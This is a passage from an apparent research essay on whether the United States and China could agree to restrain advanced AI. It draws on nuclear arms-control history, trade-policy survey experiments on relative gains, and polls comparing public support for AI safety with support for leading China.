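A serious shared danger should shorten the wait for a deal. If each state lost 50 a year without a deal instead of 5, the average wait in the first example would fall to about five weeks. But this happens only if both governments believe the danger is real. When Fearon assumes that neither state knows how much the other loses without a deal, the state that loses less holds out longer and is more likely to get its way. A government negotiating over AI could therefore gain by understating its worry about losing control.

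Some cases fit one row of the table well. In the 1960s trade talks, governments made their key concessions just before the American negotiators' legal authority ran out in 1967, which looks like haggling. The test ban and SALT I followed improvements in monitoring or avoided the need for inspectors, which suggests that fear of cheating had been an obstacle.

The arms talks of the 1950s are much harder to classify. Dulles's memo could show that the American government preferred to stay ahead, as a theorist of relative gains would expect. Evangelista concludes that American officials did not want an agreement. Fearon thinks they were holding out for a better one, because they knew the arms race was costly but expected the Soviet Union to tire of it first. The refusal of inspections fits American fear of cheating and Soviet fear of espionage. The Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan is hard to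 classify for the same reason. Fear of American dominance, desire for better terms and distrust of American promises would each have been enough for a Soviet leader to reject it.

The record is also a biased sample. Governments rarely negotiate seriously over agreements they do not expect to be able to enforce, so studies of negotiations will find a lot of haggling and little fear of cheating. These studies probably also understate concern about relative gains, because officials may not propose a deal if they know a rival would reject it for leaving that rival behind. Fearon recommends studying a whole issue over many years, including the periods without talks, and asking whether leaders believed they were missing out on large benefits. By that standard, the long delay before SALT I is as informative as the agreement.

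### How far the record applies to AI

Two countries again lead in a technology that could harm both, and each would find it hard to check what the other was doing. The next table compares the two nuclear cases with an agreement to restrain advanced AI.

| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Arms limits, 1972 | Restraint in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance between the leaders | American monopoly | Near parity | American lead of some months |
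| Who builds the technology | Governments | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Proof of the danger | Two destroyed cities | Two destroyed cities and many test explosions | Experiments and limited incidents |
| How to check compliance | Inspectors on the ground | Satellites | Data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not |
| Danger to the builder if nobody attacks | Accidents | Accidents | Possibly complete loss of control |

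The balance between the leading AI powers is closer to the nuclear balance of 1972 than to that of 1946, but verification is closer to the 1946 case because it would probably again require inspectors on the ground. A technical advance that let rivals monitor data centres remotely, as satellites let them monitor missile silos, could matter as much as a change in political will.

Private companies make the comparison with missile agreements less reliable. When Washington and Moscow agreed to limit missiles, they were limiting their own programmes. Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one between the United States and China and another among a handful of companies, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement between the two governments. Such an agreement would require each government to restrain companies that are also competing with one another at home, which could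 be difficult even for a government that did not want to get ahead of its rival.

The danger from superintelligence is also less certain than the danger from nuclear weapons was. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that all governments should in principle be able to agree to ban superintelligence, because none has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. But Truman and Stalin did not agree to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1946, even though the weapons had been proven to work. Leaders who doubt the warnings about superintelligence would be even harder to persuade.

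Rendall considers whether AI could become locked in as nuclear weapons did. He thinks the danger from superintelligence may last much longer than many writers assume, because alignment could take a long time and a solution might not last. Those writers treat it as a danger to get through once, after which a well-aligned system would keep people safe. Rendall quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. A government that thought the next rung was probably safe could keep climbing, as governments have kept their nuclear weapons from one year to the next.

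## Would people rather beat China than gain more themselves?

Researchers decide what each respondent in a survey experiment reads, so they can separate, at least among ordinary people, motives that are hard to tell apart in the historical record.

Researchers distinguish relative from absolute preferences by holding the home country's gain fixed and varying the rival's. They might tell one group of Americans that a trade deal will benefit the United States and China, and tell another group that it will benefit both countries but China more. Random assignment should make the two groups otherwise alike. People who care only about their own country's gain should support both versions equally, so any difference in support reflects how respondents feel about China's larger gain.

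### An experiment during the trade war

Yeung and Quek (2022), in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, ran an experiment of this kind in August 2018, when the United States and China were raising tariffs on each other's goods. They recruited 1,733 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read a proposal about trade with either China or an unnamed "Country X". About half read a proposal to remove limits on imports, which would make people in both countries better off. The others read a proposal to impose limits, which would help Americans and hurt people in the other country.

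Some respondents in each group also learned that the other country's gains or losses would be significantly greater than the American gains. Everyone then rated the proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly favour). The table shows how much the extra information changed average support.

| Proposal | Extra information | Change when the partner was China | Change when it was Country X |
|---|---|---|---|
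| Remove import limits, so both countries gain | The partner gains more than the US | −0.71 | −0.29 |
| Impose import limits, so the US gains and the partner loses | The partner loses more than the US gains | −0.57 | −0.80 |

In the top row, Americans liked a profitable deal less when China profited more, as a believer in relative gains would expect. The bottom row is harder to explain. Americans supported import limits less when China lost more, even in the middle of a trade war, although larger Chinese losses would have put the United States further ahead. Under Grieco's formula, if the United States gains 1 unit from import limits and China loses 1, the limits are worth 1 + 2k to an American. If China loses 3 units instead, they are worth 1 + 4k, so support should rise.

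The next table shows how several simple motives would affect support in the two cases.

| What a person cares about | Partner gains more from a deal that helps both | Partner loses more from limits that help the US |
|---|---|---|
| Only the American gain | No change | No change |
| Having the largest possible lead | Support falls | Support rises |
| Not falling behind | Support falls | No change |
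| Equality between the countries | Support falls | Support falls |
| The welfare of foreigners | Support rises | Support falls |
| Observed average | Support fell | Support fell |

Of the motives considered here, only a wish for equality fits both results on its own, but a mixture of motives could fit them too. Yeung and Quek also asked respondents to explain their answers. When the import limits would do China the greater harm, the share who cited other people's welfare rose by 16 percentage points, and the share who gave self-serving reasons fell by the same amount. Most of those who mentioned others said they did not want to hurt foreigners or make them suffer, and fewer mentioned equality or fairness.

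Yeung and Quek think people are reluctant to inflict harm because they want to see themselves as decent. Turning down a deal doesn't feel like inflicting harm, since it leaves foreigners where they were. Two findings count against the idea that fear of Chinese retaliation also lowered support for the limits. Respondents did not mention retaliation more often when China's losses were larger, and those who disliked risk did not react more strongly than others.

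Yeung and Quek conclude that people want to gain more than their trade partner when both sides are gaining, but their results support only the narrower claim that people dislike gaining less. No group was told that Americans would gain more than the Chinese, so the experiment cannot distinguish a wish to lead from a wish not to fall behind. Whether two rivals can reach cooperation through trust alone depends on which of these wishes they have.

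The effect of naming China is also uncertain. The fall of 0.71 is much larger than the fall of 0.29, but by a rough calculation from the published statistics, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten if the partner's identity made no difference. The pattern was clearer among nationalists, foreign policy hawks and Republicans, who worried more about relative gains and less about harming others when the partner was China.

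### Why other experiments found something different

Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro had already tested in 2001 whether Americans were "intuitive neorealists", people who reason about trade as Waltz thought insecure states would. According to Yeung and Quek, the study used twelve versions of a trade scenario, varying how the United States fared relative to its partner, whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, and whether the partner was rich or poor. A sizeable share of respondents reasoned like neorealists. Support for trade restrictions was highest when the United States fell behind a wealthy enemy, which fits Grieco's view that the same gap matters more with some partners than with others.

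In *Motivations for Choice*, Rousseau (2002) asked undergraduates at four American universities and members of the public in Virginia a similar question. Each person judged a trade agreement that would bring the United States small gains and its partner major ones. Respondents were more willing to accept the agreement if the partner was Russia or Canada than if it was China or Japan. Military fear cannot fully explain the difference, because Japan was an American ally, and the answers resemble the worry about Japanese industry in the late 1980s. But since the partner gained more in every version, some respondents may have disliked trade with China or Japan on any terms.

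*The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (Mutz and Kim, 2017) seems to contradict Yeung and Quek. In December 2013, Mutz and Kim surveyed 2,350 people from a nationally representative panel, a better sample than Mechanical Turk provides. They described a trade policy that would create a certain number of American jobs and either create or destroy jobs in the partner country. Average support on a four-point scale was 2.78 in one case and 2.74 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As long as Americans gained jobs, respondents on average did not seem to mind whether the partner country gained or lost them.

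The average combined two groups with opposite preferences. Mutz and Kim had measured "social dominance orientation", a preference for hierarchy between groups over equality, two to three months earlier. People who scored below the median preferred the policy that helped both countries, while those who scored above it preferred the policy that hurt the partner. So did people who believed that trade helps one country's workers only by hurting another's, who made up about half the sample.

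Mutz and Kim also varied more than the relative gain. When the partner country lost jobs, the American lead grew but foreigners were also harmed, and the same person may have liked the lead and disliked the harm. Suppose someone values each unit of American gain at 1 and each unit of American lead at 0.5, and counts each unit of harm to foreigners as a loss of 1. A policy that brings both countries 2 units is worth 2 to this person. A policy that brings the United States 2 and takes 2 from its partner is worth 2 + (0.5 × 4) − 2, which is also 2. The person would appear indifferent to what happens to the partner, despite caring about both the lead and the harm. Yeung and Quek avoided this problem by comparing two deals in which both countries gained.

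Other differences between the studies may also matter. Mutz and Kim asked about jobs, to which people are especially sensitive, more than four years before the trade war. Yeung and Quek asked about "welfare" and named China in half their scenarios. Yeung and Quek's design is a cleaner test of whether people mind another country gaining more than their own, while Mutz and Kim's is more useful for showing how much people differ.

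Their study also shows that favouring one's own country is different from wanting to beat another. Only 22 per cent of respondents supported a policy that would cost one American job and create 1,000 jobs abroad. Someone who thinks a government owes more to its own citizens would not support it even if they did not care about national standing.

True positional concern can lead people to accept a loss. Mutz and Kim retell an Eastern European folk tale in which God offers a peasant, Vladimir, any wish, on condition that his neighbour Ivan receives double. Vladimir asks to lose an eye. If each eye counts as 1, the wish is worth −1 + k to him under Grieco's formula, so his k must be above 1 for him to want it. Psychologists have found people who choose this way in experiments, though Mutz and Kim doubt that most people would. Vladimir accepts his loss only because Ivan's is greater, so he would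 not want a disaster that hurt them both equally.

Respondents may also misjudge their own country's gain when the other country's outcome changes. Mutz and Kim checked how people had understood the scenarios and found that they thought Americans gained more when the partner lost jobs, although the number of American jobs was the same. Yeung and Quek gave no figures, so a reader told that China would gain "significantly" more could have inferred that the American gain was small. Some of the apparent concern for relative gains may therefore come from misunderstanding how much Americans would gain.

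### Fairness can look like rivalry

In the ultimatum game, a standard economics experiment, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with a stranger. If the stranger refuses, neither gets anything. Many people refuse low offers. Someone who turns down $2 out of $10 has a k above one third under Grieco's formula, but they give up the $2 because the offer seems unfair, not because they expect the other player to spend the remaining $8 on an attack.

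A citizen who objects to a deal that favours China might be objecting because it seems unfair. In *Fair Share?*, Brutger and Rathbun (2021) used a national survey of Americans to study two ideas of fairness: equality, where both sides get the same, and equity, where each side's reward matches its contribution. They found that Americans object more to an unfair outcome when it leaves their own country behind than when it leaves the other country behind. Americans are also more opposed to an agreement when their own country cuts tariffs by more than its partners do.

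This asymmetry makes concern for fairness hard to distinguish from concern for relative position, because in both cases people protest mainly when they are losing. Researchers could separate the two by holding each country's gains fixed and varying what it contributes. If China gains more but has also opened its market further, people who care about fairness should object less, while people who fear Chinese power should object just as much, because China ends up equally strong.

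Ideas about fairness may also come from experiences unrelated to foreign rivals. ProMarket's *How Race Shapes Americans' Views of Fairness and Trade* (2026) describes a reanalysis of responses from 2,674 white and Black participants in Brutger and Rathbun's survey. The researchers expected the two groups to judge fairness in trade differently because they live in largely separate communities with different beliefs about whether existing institutions are neutral. Fear of Chinese power would not easily explain such a difference, since both groups face the same China.

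The reason people object to China gaining more matters for negotiators. A public that mainly wants fairness might accept a deal with visibly equal obligations, even if China gained somewhat more from it. But equal obligations will not reassure people who fear what China would do with its gains.

### What happens when people expect to be overtaken

Very few experiments have asked people in both the United States and China the same questions. *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation* (Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger, 2022) reports one, conducted in the winter of 2020–21 with 1,900 Americans and 2,494 Chinese. Respondents read that their government was considering a trade agreement. Most also saw a forecast, with a graph, of how their country's economy would compare with the partner's by 2030. Some read that their country would pull further ahead of an unnamed partner, and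 others that the partner would overtake it. Another group in each country read that China would overtake the United States.

Nguyen and colleagues changed the expected balance of power and left people to judge what the agreement would mean, without saying who would gain more from it. Their study is therefore useful for learning what might raise or lower k, but it is a poor measure of k itself.

They measured support on a scale from −2 to 2. Americans who saw no forecast averaged 0.7. Those who expected an unnamed country to overtake them averaged 0.4, and those who expected China to do so averaged 0.1. Among Chinese respondents, expecting to fall behind an unnamed country lowered average support by 18 per cent, from about 0.8 to 0.7. In both countries, people who expected to pull ahead of an unnamed partner were not significantly more supportive than people who saw no forecast.

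Nguyen and colleagues describe the American results as falls of 43 and 86 per cent. These percentages are large mainly because zero lies in the middle of the scale, and they don't mean that almost everyone turned against trade with China. If they had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, the 86 per cent fall would have been 16 per cent, from an average of 3.7 to 3.1. That is still a considerable shift for a short text and a graph to produce.

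The American results fit the idea that states become more sensitive to relative gains when they decline. Nguyen and colleagues analyzed statistically why opinions changed, and found that people who expected their country to decline also expected it to lose out in the international order, which made them less willing to cooperate. This is closer to Powell's reasoning than to a simple dislike of coming second. Republicans, independents and Democrats all reacted this way, though Democrats did so less strongly.

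The Chinese results are harder to explain. Respondents who learned that China would overtake the United States gave the trade agreement the lowest support of any Chinese group, 28 per cent below those who saw no forecast, although the prospect of winning should have made them more willing to trade. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that people were simply reacting to the name of the United States at a time of tension. The same could be true of Americans who read about China. Everyone who judged a deal with the named rival also saw a forecast, so the experiment cannot separate dislike of the rival from fear of being overtaken.

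The published version, *Great Power Dynamics and International Economic Cooperation* (2024), concludes that citizens of a rising power support cooperation more than those of a declining one. The earlier figures suggest that this difference comes mostly from the declining side. If the same is true of AI policy, telling Americans that they are about to lose their lead would reduce support for cooperation, but telling them that the lead is secure would not increase it much.

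### How Chinese citizens reacted to American restrictions

People may also refuse to cooperate because the other side refused first. Steinberg and Tan (2022), in *Public Responses to Foreign Protectionism*, tested this in China with three online experiments of around 3,000 people each. The respondents were younger and better educated than the average Chinese citizen. Some answered a question about China's trade policy straight away, while others first read a reminder that the United States had raised its trade barriers. They answered on a scale from 0 (raise Chinese barriers a lot) to 10 (lower them a lot).

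| When | Political background | Effect of the reminder on support for open trade |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | A truce in the trade war | About −0.7 |
| July–August 2019 | Sharp escalation | −0.7 |
| April–May 2021 | New American president, tariffs still in place | −0.9 |

In April 2019 the reminder doubled the share of respondents who wanted more protection, from 13 to 26 per cent. The trade war itself seems to have had a larger effect. By the summer, after Washington had raised tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese exports and restricted sales to the telecommunications company Huawei, average support for open trade among people who saw no reminder was about 2 points lower than in the spring. Steinberg and Tan found no strong evidence that Chinese propaganda explained the fall. The reminder had a similar effect in all three periods, although state media covered trade very differently in each.

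The first two surveys included parallel experiments on technology. Respondents who read about American restrictions on high-technology products were much less likely to favour technology cooperation with foreign firms. This result is the most relevant to AI. It suggests that American export controls may reduce public support in China for working with foreigners on technology, whether or not they slow Chinese developers.

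Steinberg and Tan explain their findings by reciprocity, people's wish to treat another country as it has treated theirs. A wish to retaliate against the United States accounted for only a small part of the fall in support for open trade. People who thought that China had faced protectionism also became less willing to trade with other countries in general. A shorter experiment in Argentina, which President Trump had just threatened with tariffs on steel and aluminium, produced a similar reaction.

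These experiments show how easily an observer could mistake retaliation for concern about relative gains. They do not measure that concern, because no participant had to choose between a larger Chinese gain and a smaller American one. A Chinese citizen who rejects a profitable deal with the United States may want to keep China ahead, or may be retaliating against an American tariff. If the motive is retaliation, the citizen's attitude should soften if the tariff is removed.

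International rules also had some influence. In the summer of 2019, respondents who read about American tariffs were 0.4 points more supportive of open trade if they also learned that retaliating would break World Trade Organization rules. This reminder offset more than half of the reaction to the tariffs, which gives the institutionalists modest support. Neither public could be reminded of comparable rules for AI, because none exist.

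Many Chinese people are suspicious of the United States but still support some cooperation with it. In *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues report that only 17 per cent of respondents surveyed from April to June 2025 saw the United States as a friend, but a majority wanted Beijing to combine cooperation with containment.

### Do officials think the same way?

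Yeung and Quek, Mutz and Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, and Steinberg and Tan all questioned ordinary citizens. Comparable evidence is missing for the American and Chinese officials who would negotiate over AI, so it is unclear whether they would give up more than the public would, or less, to keep the other country from gaining more than their own.

Realists have traditionally expected the American government and public to differ greatly, with the government following the balance of power even though the public finds such reasoning distasteful. The political scientist Daniel Drezner (2008) re-examined three decades of surveys and experiments and found that Americans seemed quite comfortable with realist logic. This makes it less likely that surveys of the public badly understate how much officials care about relative position, but Drezner studied the public, so his evidence cannot show how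 officials compare.

Mutz and Kim's respondents offer a small clue to how officials might differ from the public. Older, richer and better-educated people were more likely to see trade as a contest that one country must lose, and most senior officials fit that description. However, a strong preference for hierarchy was most common among men with little education. Officials' briefings, responsibilities and careers also set them apart from other people of their age and income, so they could differ from the public in either direction.

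Public opinion can still constrain leaders. Steinberg and Tan note that China's Ministry of Commerce invited public comment in 2018 on how to respond to American tariffs, and that the leadership later justified its retaliation partly by saying that the public supported it. Moderates and hardliners among the Chinese elite agreed that China should retaliate. President Xi Jinping went further, arguing that rising protectionism was forcing China to rely on itself. His reasoning resembles that of Steinberg and Tan's respondents, although he may have been justifying something he already wanted to do.

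### From trade deals to a shared catastrophe

All these studies concern trade or economic cooperation, where the worst outcome is lost income or jobs. None gives people a choice between falling behind a rival and risking a catastrophe for both countries.

One of Rousseau's findings comes closer to this choice. Some people pursued relative gains when there was something to win but considered only their own losses when there was something to lose. Such people would mind a trade deal that gave the other side more, but would judge domination and catastrophe by the harm to themselves. This would make them more cautious about AI, but perhaps not enough to hold back. In the original illustration, if a state with k = 0.25 applied its positional concern only to victory, its threshold would fall from 13.5 to 11 times the harm of domination. It would still race against a racing rival if catastrophe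 were ten times as bad as domination.

The reluctance to harm foreigners may not carry over to AI either. Yeung and Quek told people plainly that a policy would hurt Chinese citizens, but someone who supports faster AI development can think of it as protecting Americans, and any harm to the Chinese is uncertain and some way off. To test this, researchers would have to state the risk to both populations and vary only what the rival stood to gain. Pollsters have mostly asked simpler questions, such as whether leading in AI matters more than safety.

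## Do the public and elites put leading in AI above making it safe?

When pollsters make Americans choose between safer AI and staying ahead of China, more choose safety. The margin is very large when the tradeoff for safety is slower development, and much smaller when it is a possible Chinese lead. In an experiment in China, people asked to choose between safety and innovation showed hardly any preference between them.

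### How much Americans care about leading

In June 2026, 43 per cent of Americans called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults. Another 34 per cent called it somewhat important, and 22 per cent called it not too or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54 per cent against 34 per cent), and people aged 65 and over were more likely to do so than those under 30 (56 per cent against 26 per cent).

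Many Americans think their country is already behind in AI. In the same survey, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced, 12 per cent thought the United States was, 18 per cent thought the two were level, and a third were not sure. Most estimates of the best models, however, put the United States some months ahead. Pessimism about the future is just as common. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project in which just 15 per cent were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years.

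RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a stronger wish to lead. In spring 2025, RAND asked a representative sample of 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Thirty-seven per cent answered 10, and 72 per cent answered 6 or more. Thirty-eight per cent gave the highest rating when asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader.

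RAND concluded that the public agreed with the White House that the country must win the race. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because respondents did not have to choose between winning and safety and could give both a 10. The difference between 37 per cent in one survey and 43 per cent in the other does not show a change in opinion, because the surveys used different scales.

RAND found that among people of the same sex, age and education, those who knew more about AI applications such as ChatGPT rated American leadership as more important, but were no more or less worried about China leading. RAND takes this to mean that many Americans want to lead because they see opportunities in the technology, while their worry about a Chinese lead comes from their general view of China. If so, some of the wish to lead is a wish for absolute gains. But people who like AI probably also use it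 more, so familiarity may not be what makes them value leadership.

### When safety has a price

In September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 adults about AI. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was an extremely or very important goal for government policy, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers about human control but differed more over competition with other countries.

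Those respondents could rate every goal as very important if they wished. Other pollsters attached a cost to safety:

- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked adults in September whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.
- A Fox News poll in May, which Balara (2026) describes in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, asked 1,002 registered voters whether regulation should put the public interest or innovation first.
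- Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in March which was the bigger risk, regulating AI companies only lightly or imposing "strict government regulations" that might let a country like China take the lead.
- The polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters in April whether they wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes the result only as a majority.

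| Poll | Possible cost of safety | Chose safety or regulation | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Slower development | 86% | 9% |
| Balara | Less emphasis on innovation | 80% | 19% |
| Napolitan News Service | A country like China might lead | 43% | 33% |
| Swartz | The US might lose its lead to China | A majority | A minority |

Support for safety looks much weaker in the Napolitan poll, but the mention of China may not be the only reason. Respondents compared two risks instead of choosing a policy, and 23 per cent said they were not sure. "Strict government regulations" also sounds less appealing than independent safety standards, and someone who distrusts government might prefer the standards regardless of China.

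People may also interpret the Change Research question differently depending on which country they think is ahead. Over a third of Americans think China already is, so they see no American lead to lose. They might choose stricter rules for that reason, or reject them because they think the US needs to catch up.

People can care about both leading in AI and making it safe. Older Americans are the most likely to call leadership very important, and in the Fox News poll they were also the most likely to put protecting the public ahead of innovation (88 per cent did, compared with 66 per cent of voters under 30). In March 2025, Change Research surveyed 2,299 registered voters. A majority wanted stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive, and a majority also wanted the United States to keep its lead and slow China's progress. These goals are compatible if Washington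 can hold China back by other means, such as restricting its supply of chips, and conflict only when American restraint lets China pull ahead.

Few people want development to stop for good. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 per cent thought companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 per cent thought they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

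Quinnipiac also came close to asking which of the two fears is greater. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI doing so. But the people who might misuse AI include criminals, companies and the respondents' own government as well as China, so the 52 per cent are not all afraid of a rival state. Concern about AI itself was also common, with 73 per cent of all respondents at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

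### Would Americans cooperate with China on AI?

In an experiment published in 2019, before ChatGPT made AI a familiar subject, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe told American respondents that an arms race in AI was beginning between the United States and China (GovAI, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*). Some people read nothing more, while others also read one of three short articles. The first argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, the second warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and the third combined that warning with an appeal to use AI for the good of all humanity.

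Everyone then considered two statements. One said that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other said that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. On average, Americans weakly agreed with both. Their answers to the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, where −1 would mean that everyone who favoured one policy opposed the other to the same degree.

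The warning about war, which quoted Elon Musk, reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. The other two articles had little effect, though one contained much the same warning and quoted Stephen Hawking. Since only one of two similar messages worked, the experiment is weak evidence that warnings about a shared danger change people's minds. It does show that many Americans saw no contradiction between arming against China and cooperating with it, at least until someone explained it to them.

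Zhang and Dafoe's second statement was about giving up a relative advantage to avoid a shared loss, which is closer to the choice the two governments face than most recent questions are. In 2026, Fox News asked voters a vaguer question, whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. Voters split 51 to 49 per cent. About six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, and about six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. The question did not single out China, and a voter willing to coordinate with Britain might refuse to coordinate with China.

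American opinion about China in general has softened. In a Chicago Council and Ipsos survey cited by the foreign policy magazine Responsible Statecraft, 53 per cent of Americans preferred cooperation with China and 44 per cent preferred limiting its power. Sensitive technology is an exception. In a poll covered by OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs, Iran* (2026), seven in ten would lower tariffs on China if it bought more American farm products, but the same share would bar US companies from selling it sensitive high-tech products.

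Grieco and Powell would both expect this pattern, because advanced technology, unlike soya beans, can add to a rival's military strength. People may also simply want to keep valuable inventions out of a competitor's hands. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, only 5 per cent of Americans thought AI would be good for relations with China.

### Polls by advocacy groups

Organisations that campaign on AI or China policy also commission polls. They have an interest in the answers and can choose which questions to ask and which results to publicise, so their figures deserve more caution than those of universities and news organisations.

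Groups that favour regulation report strong support for it. Jones (2026), *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, covers a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members fear AI threatens their jobs and art. More Americans supported safeguards on AI than thought it important to lead China in technology. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* concludes that voters of both parties want binding standards for advanced AI and a way to stop it.

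The most informative of these polls, published in or before 2024, asked the same people about AI policy twice, the second time after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. It comes from America's New Majority Project, which argues against restrictions on the grounds that China could take the lead.

| Preferred policy | Before considering a Chinese lead | After |
|---|---|---|
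| Limit rapid AI development in the US | 66% | 50% |
| Let Americans develop AI as fast as possible | 19% | 33% |

Support for the restrictions fell by about a quarter after the poll mentioned the threat, and their lead shrank from 47 percentage points to 17. They remained ahead even though the group behind the poll wanted to show how the threat could weaken them. Some of the shift may have come from the format, because people who hear an argument and then the same question again may guess that the pollster expects a new answer. Asking separate, randomly chosen groups would have avoided this.

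Small changes in wording could account for other differences between polls. In the same survey, 43 per cent thought the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid AI development at home. In the Napolitan poll, only 33 per cent were more worried about regulations that might let China lead than about companies working with little regulation. The first question named the Communist Party and took its lead as given, while the Napolitan question referred to "countries like China" and presented their lead only as a possibility. The first question also compared the Chinese threat with rapid development, which many people would find less worrying than lightly regulated companies.

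America's New Majority Project also found that 74 per cent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI, and only 4 per cent trusted it a great deal. This is a fear of cheating, which good inspections could ease, and people can have it without caring whether their country leads in AI.

Two think tanks with their own political aims found more willingness to deal with Beijing in general. In *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It*, a memo for Third Way, Sagatelova and Guha (2026) report that 69 per cent of 1,000 registered voters wanted Washington to work with China where the two countries' interests aligned, more than double the share who said something similar three years earlier. American Compass found that Americans preferred a deal for more economic cooperation to a hard line by 66 to 12 per cent. Even the "China hawks" in its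 survey, who saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip exports, preferred a deal by 55 to 24 per cent. Young people were more open than others to exporting older chips, but they also overwhelmingly opposed selling China the most advanced ones.

### How Chinese and American preferences compare

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, including just over 2,000 each in China and the United States. The survey used a choice experiment, in which people choose between options with randomly varied features and researchers infer from those choices what people care about.

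Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and chose one from each pair. Each proposal aimed either to better protect people from harm from AI or to strengthen innovation. Either governments or technology firms would draw up the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. Because the researchers combined these features at random, they could work out how much each one changed a proposal's chance of being chosen. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

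| Change in the proposal | United States | China | All seven countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instead of innovation | +16.8 | +1.3 | +12.5 |
| Governments instead of technology firms | +2.8 | +10.5 | +2.9 |
| International instead of national rules | +0.4 | −4.0 | +2.9 |

These figures understate how often people chose safety when the two proposals had different aims, because both proposals in a pair often had the same one. By a rough calculation, Americans chose the safer proposal about 65 per cent of the time in those cases, and Chinese respondents about 51 per cent. If people in China had no preference between the aims, a difference between them as large as the one found there would appear by chance about seven times in 100.

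Chinese respondents' average support for regulating AI was 5.6 on a seven-point scale, the highest of the seven countries, compared with 5.4 in the United States. They were also the most likely to see AI as an opportunity. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on economic growth through technology. If that is the reason, the Chinese result reflects hope for absolute gains more than a wish to beat the United States.

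Support for international rules was also weaker in the two leading AI powers than in the other five countries, where respondents preferred them to national rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference, which fits the near-even split in the Fox News poll. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with research on trade and the environment, where people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position. This is a bad sign for joint restraint, although "international" in the experiment meant rules agreed by many countries. Someone in China might reject those as Western rules but accept a direct agreement between Beijing and Washington as equals.

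Across all seven countries, the preference for safety was slightly stronger in warfare (13.7 points) than in the workplace (12.1) or policing (11.8). If fear of falling behind a rival made people willing to sacrifice safety, the preference should have been weakest in warfare, especially since respondents had just read that AI could bring advantages on the battlefield. But they had also read about arms races and the loss of human responsibility, and the proposals included no information about what other countries' armed forces would do.

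### Do elites care less about safety?

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The elites' preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 percentage points weaker. They also leaned 8.6 points more towards government authority over technology firms, but the two groups did not differ clearly on international rules.

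The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and it pools seven countries with very different attitudes. Part of the gap may reflect where the elites live. About 48 per cent of the Indian sample and 35 per cent of the Chinese sample had high incomes by local standards, compared with 13 per cent of the American sample, so Indians and Chinese were probably overrepresented among the elites. The Indian and Chinese samples also had the weakest preference for safety.

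An example with invented proportions shows how much this could matter. Suppose 60 per cent of elites and 20 per cent of non-elites live in China or India, where everyone's safety preference is 2 points, and the rest live in countries where everyone's is 17. These preferences are close to the averages in the experiment. Elites would then average 8 points and non-elites 14, a gap of 6 points, even though elites and non-elites in the same country had the same preference.

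Even if the gap were real, we could infer little from it about the people who would negotiate over AI, because this elite could include a dentist or bank manager who has never dealt with a foreign government.

### What a cleaner question would ask

Unlike Yeung and Quek's trade experiment, these surveys do not hold one country's gain fixed while varying the other's. A person who wants America to lead may expect better medicines and higher wages, fear a Chinese attack, or simply want to be first. Someone who chooses stricter rules may likewise be thinking of fraud or lost jobs, which can harm Americans without harming China, rather than AI that escapes control and harms both countries.

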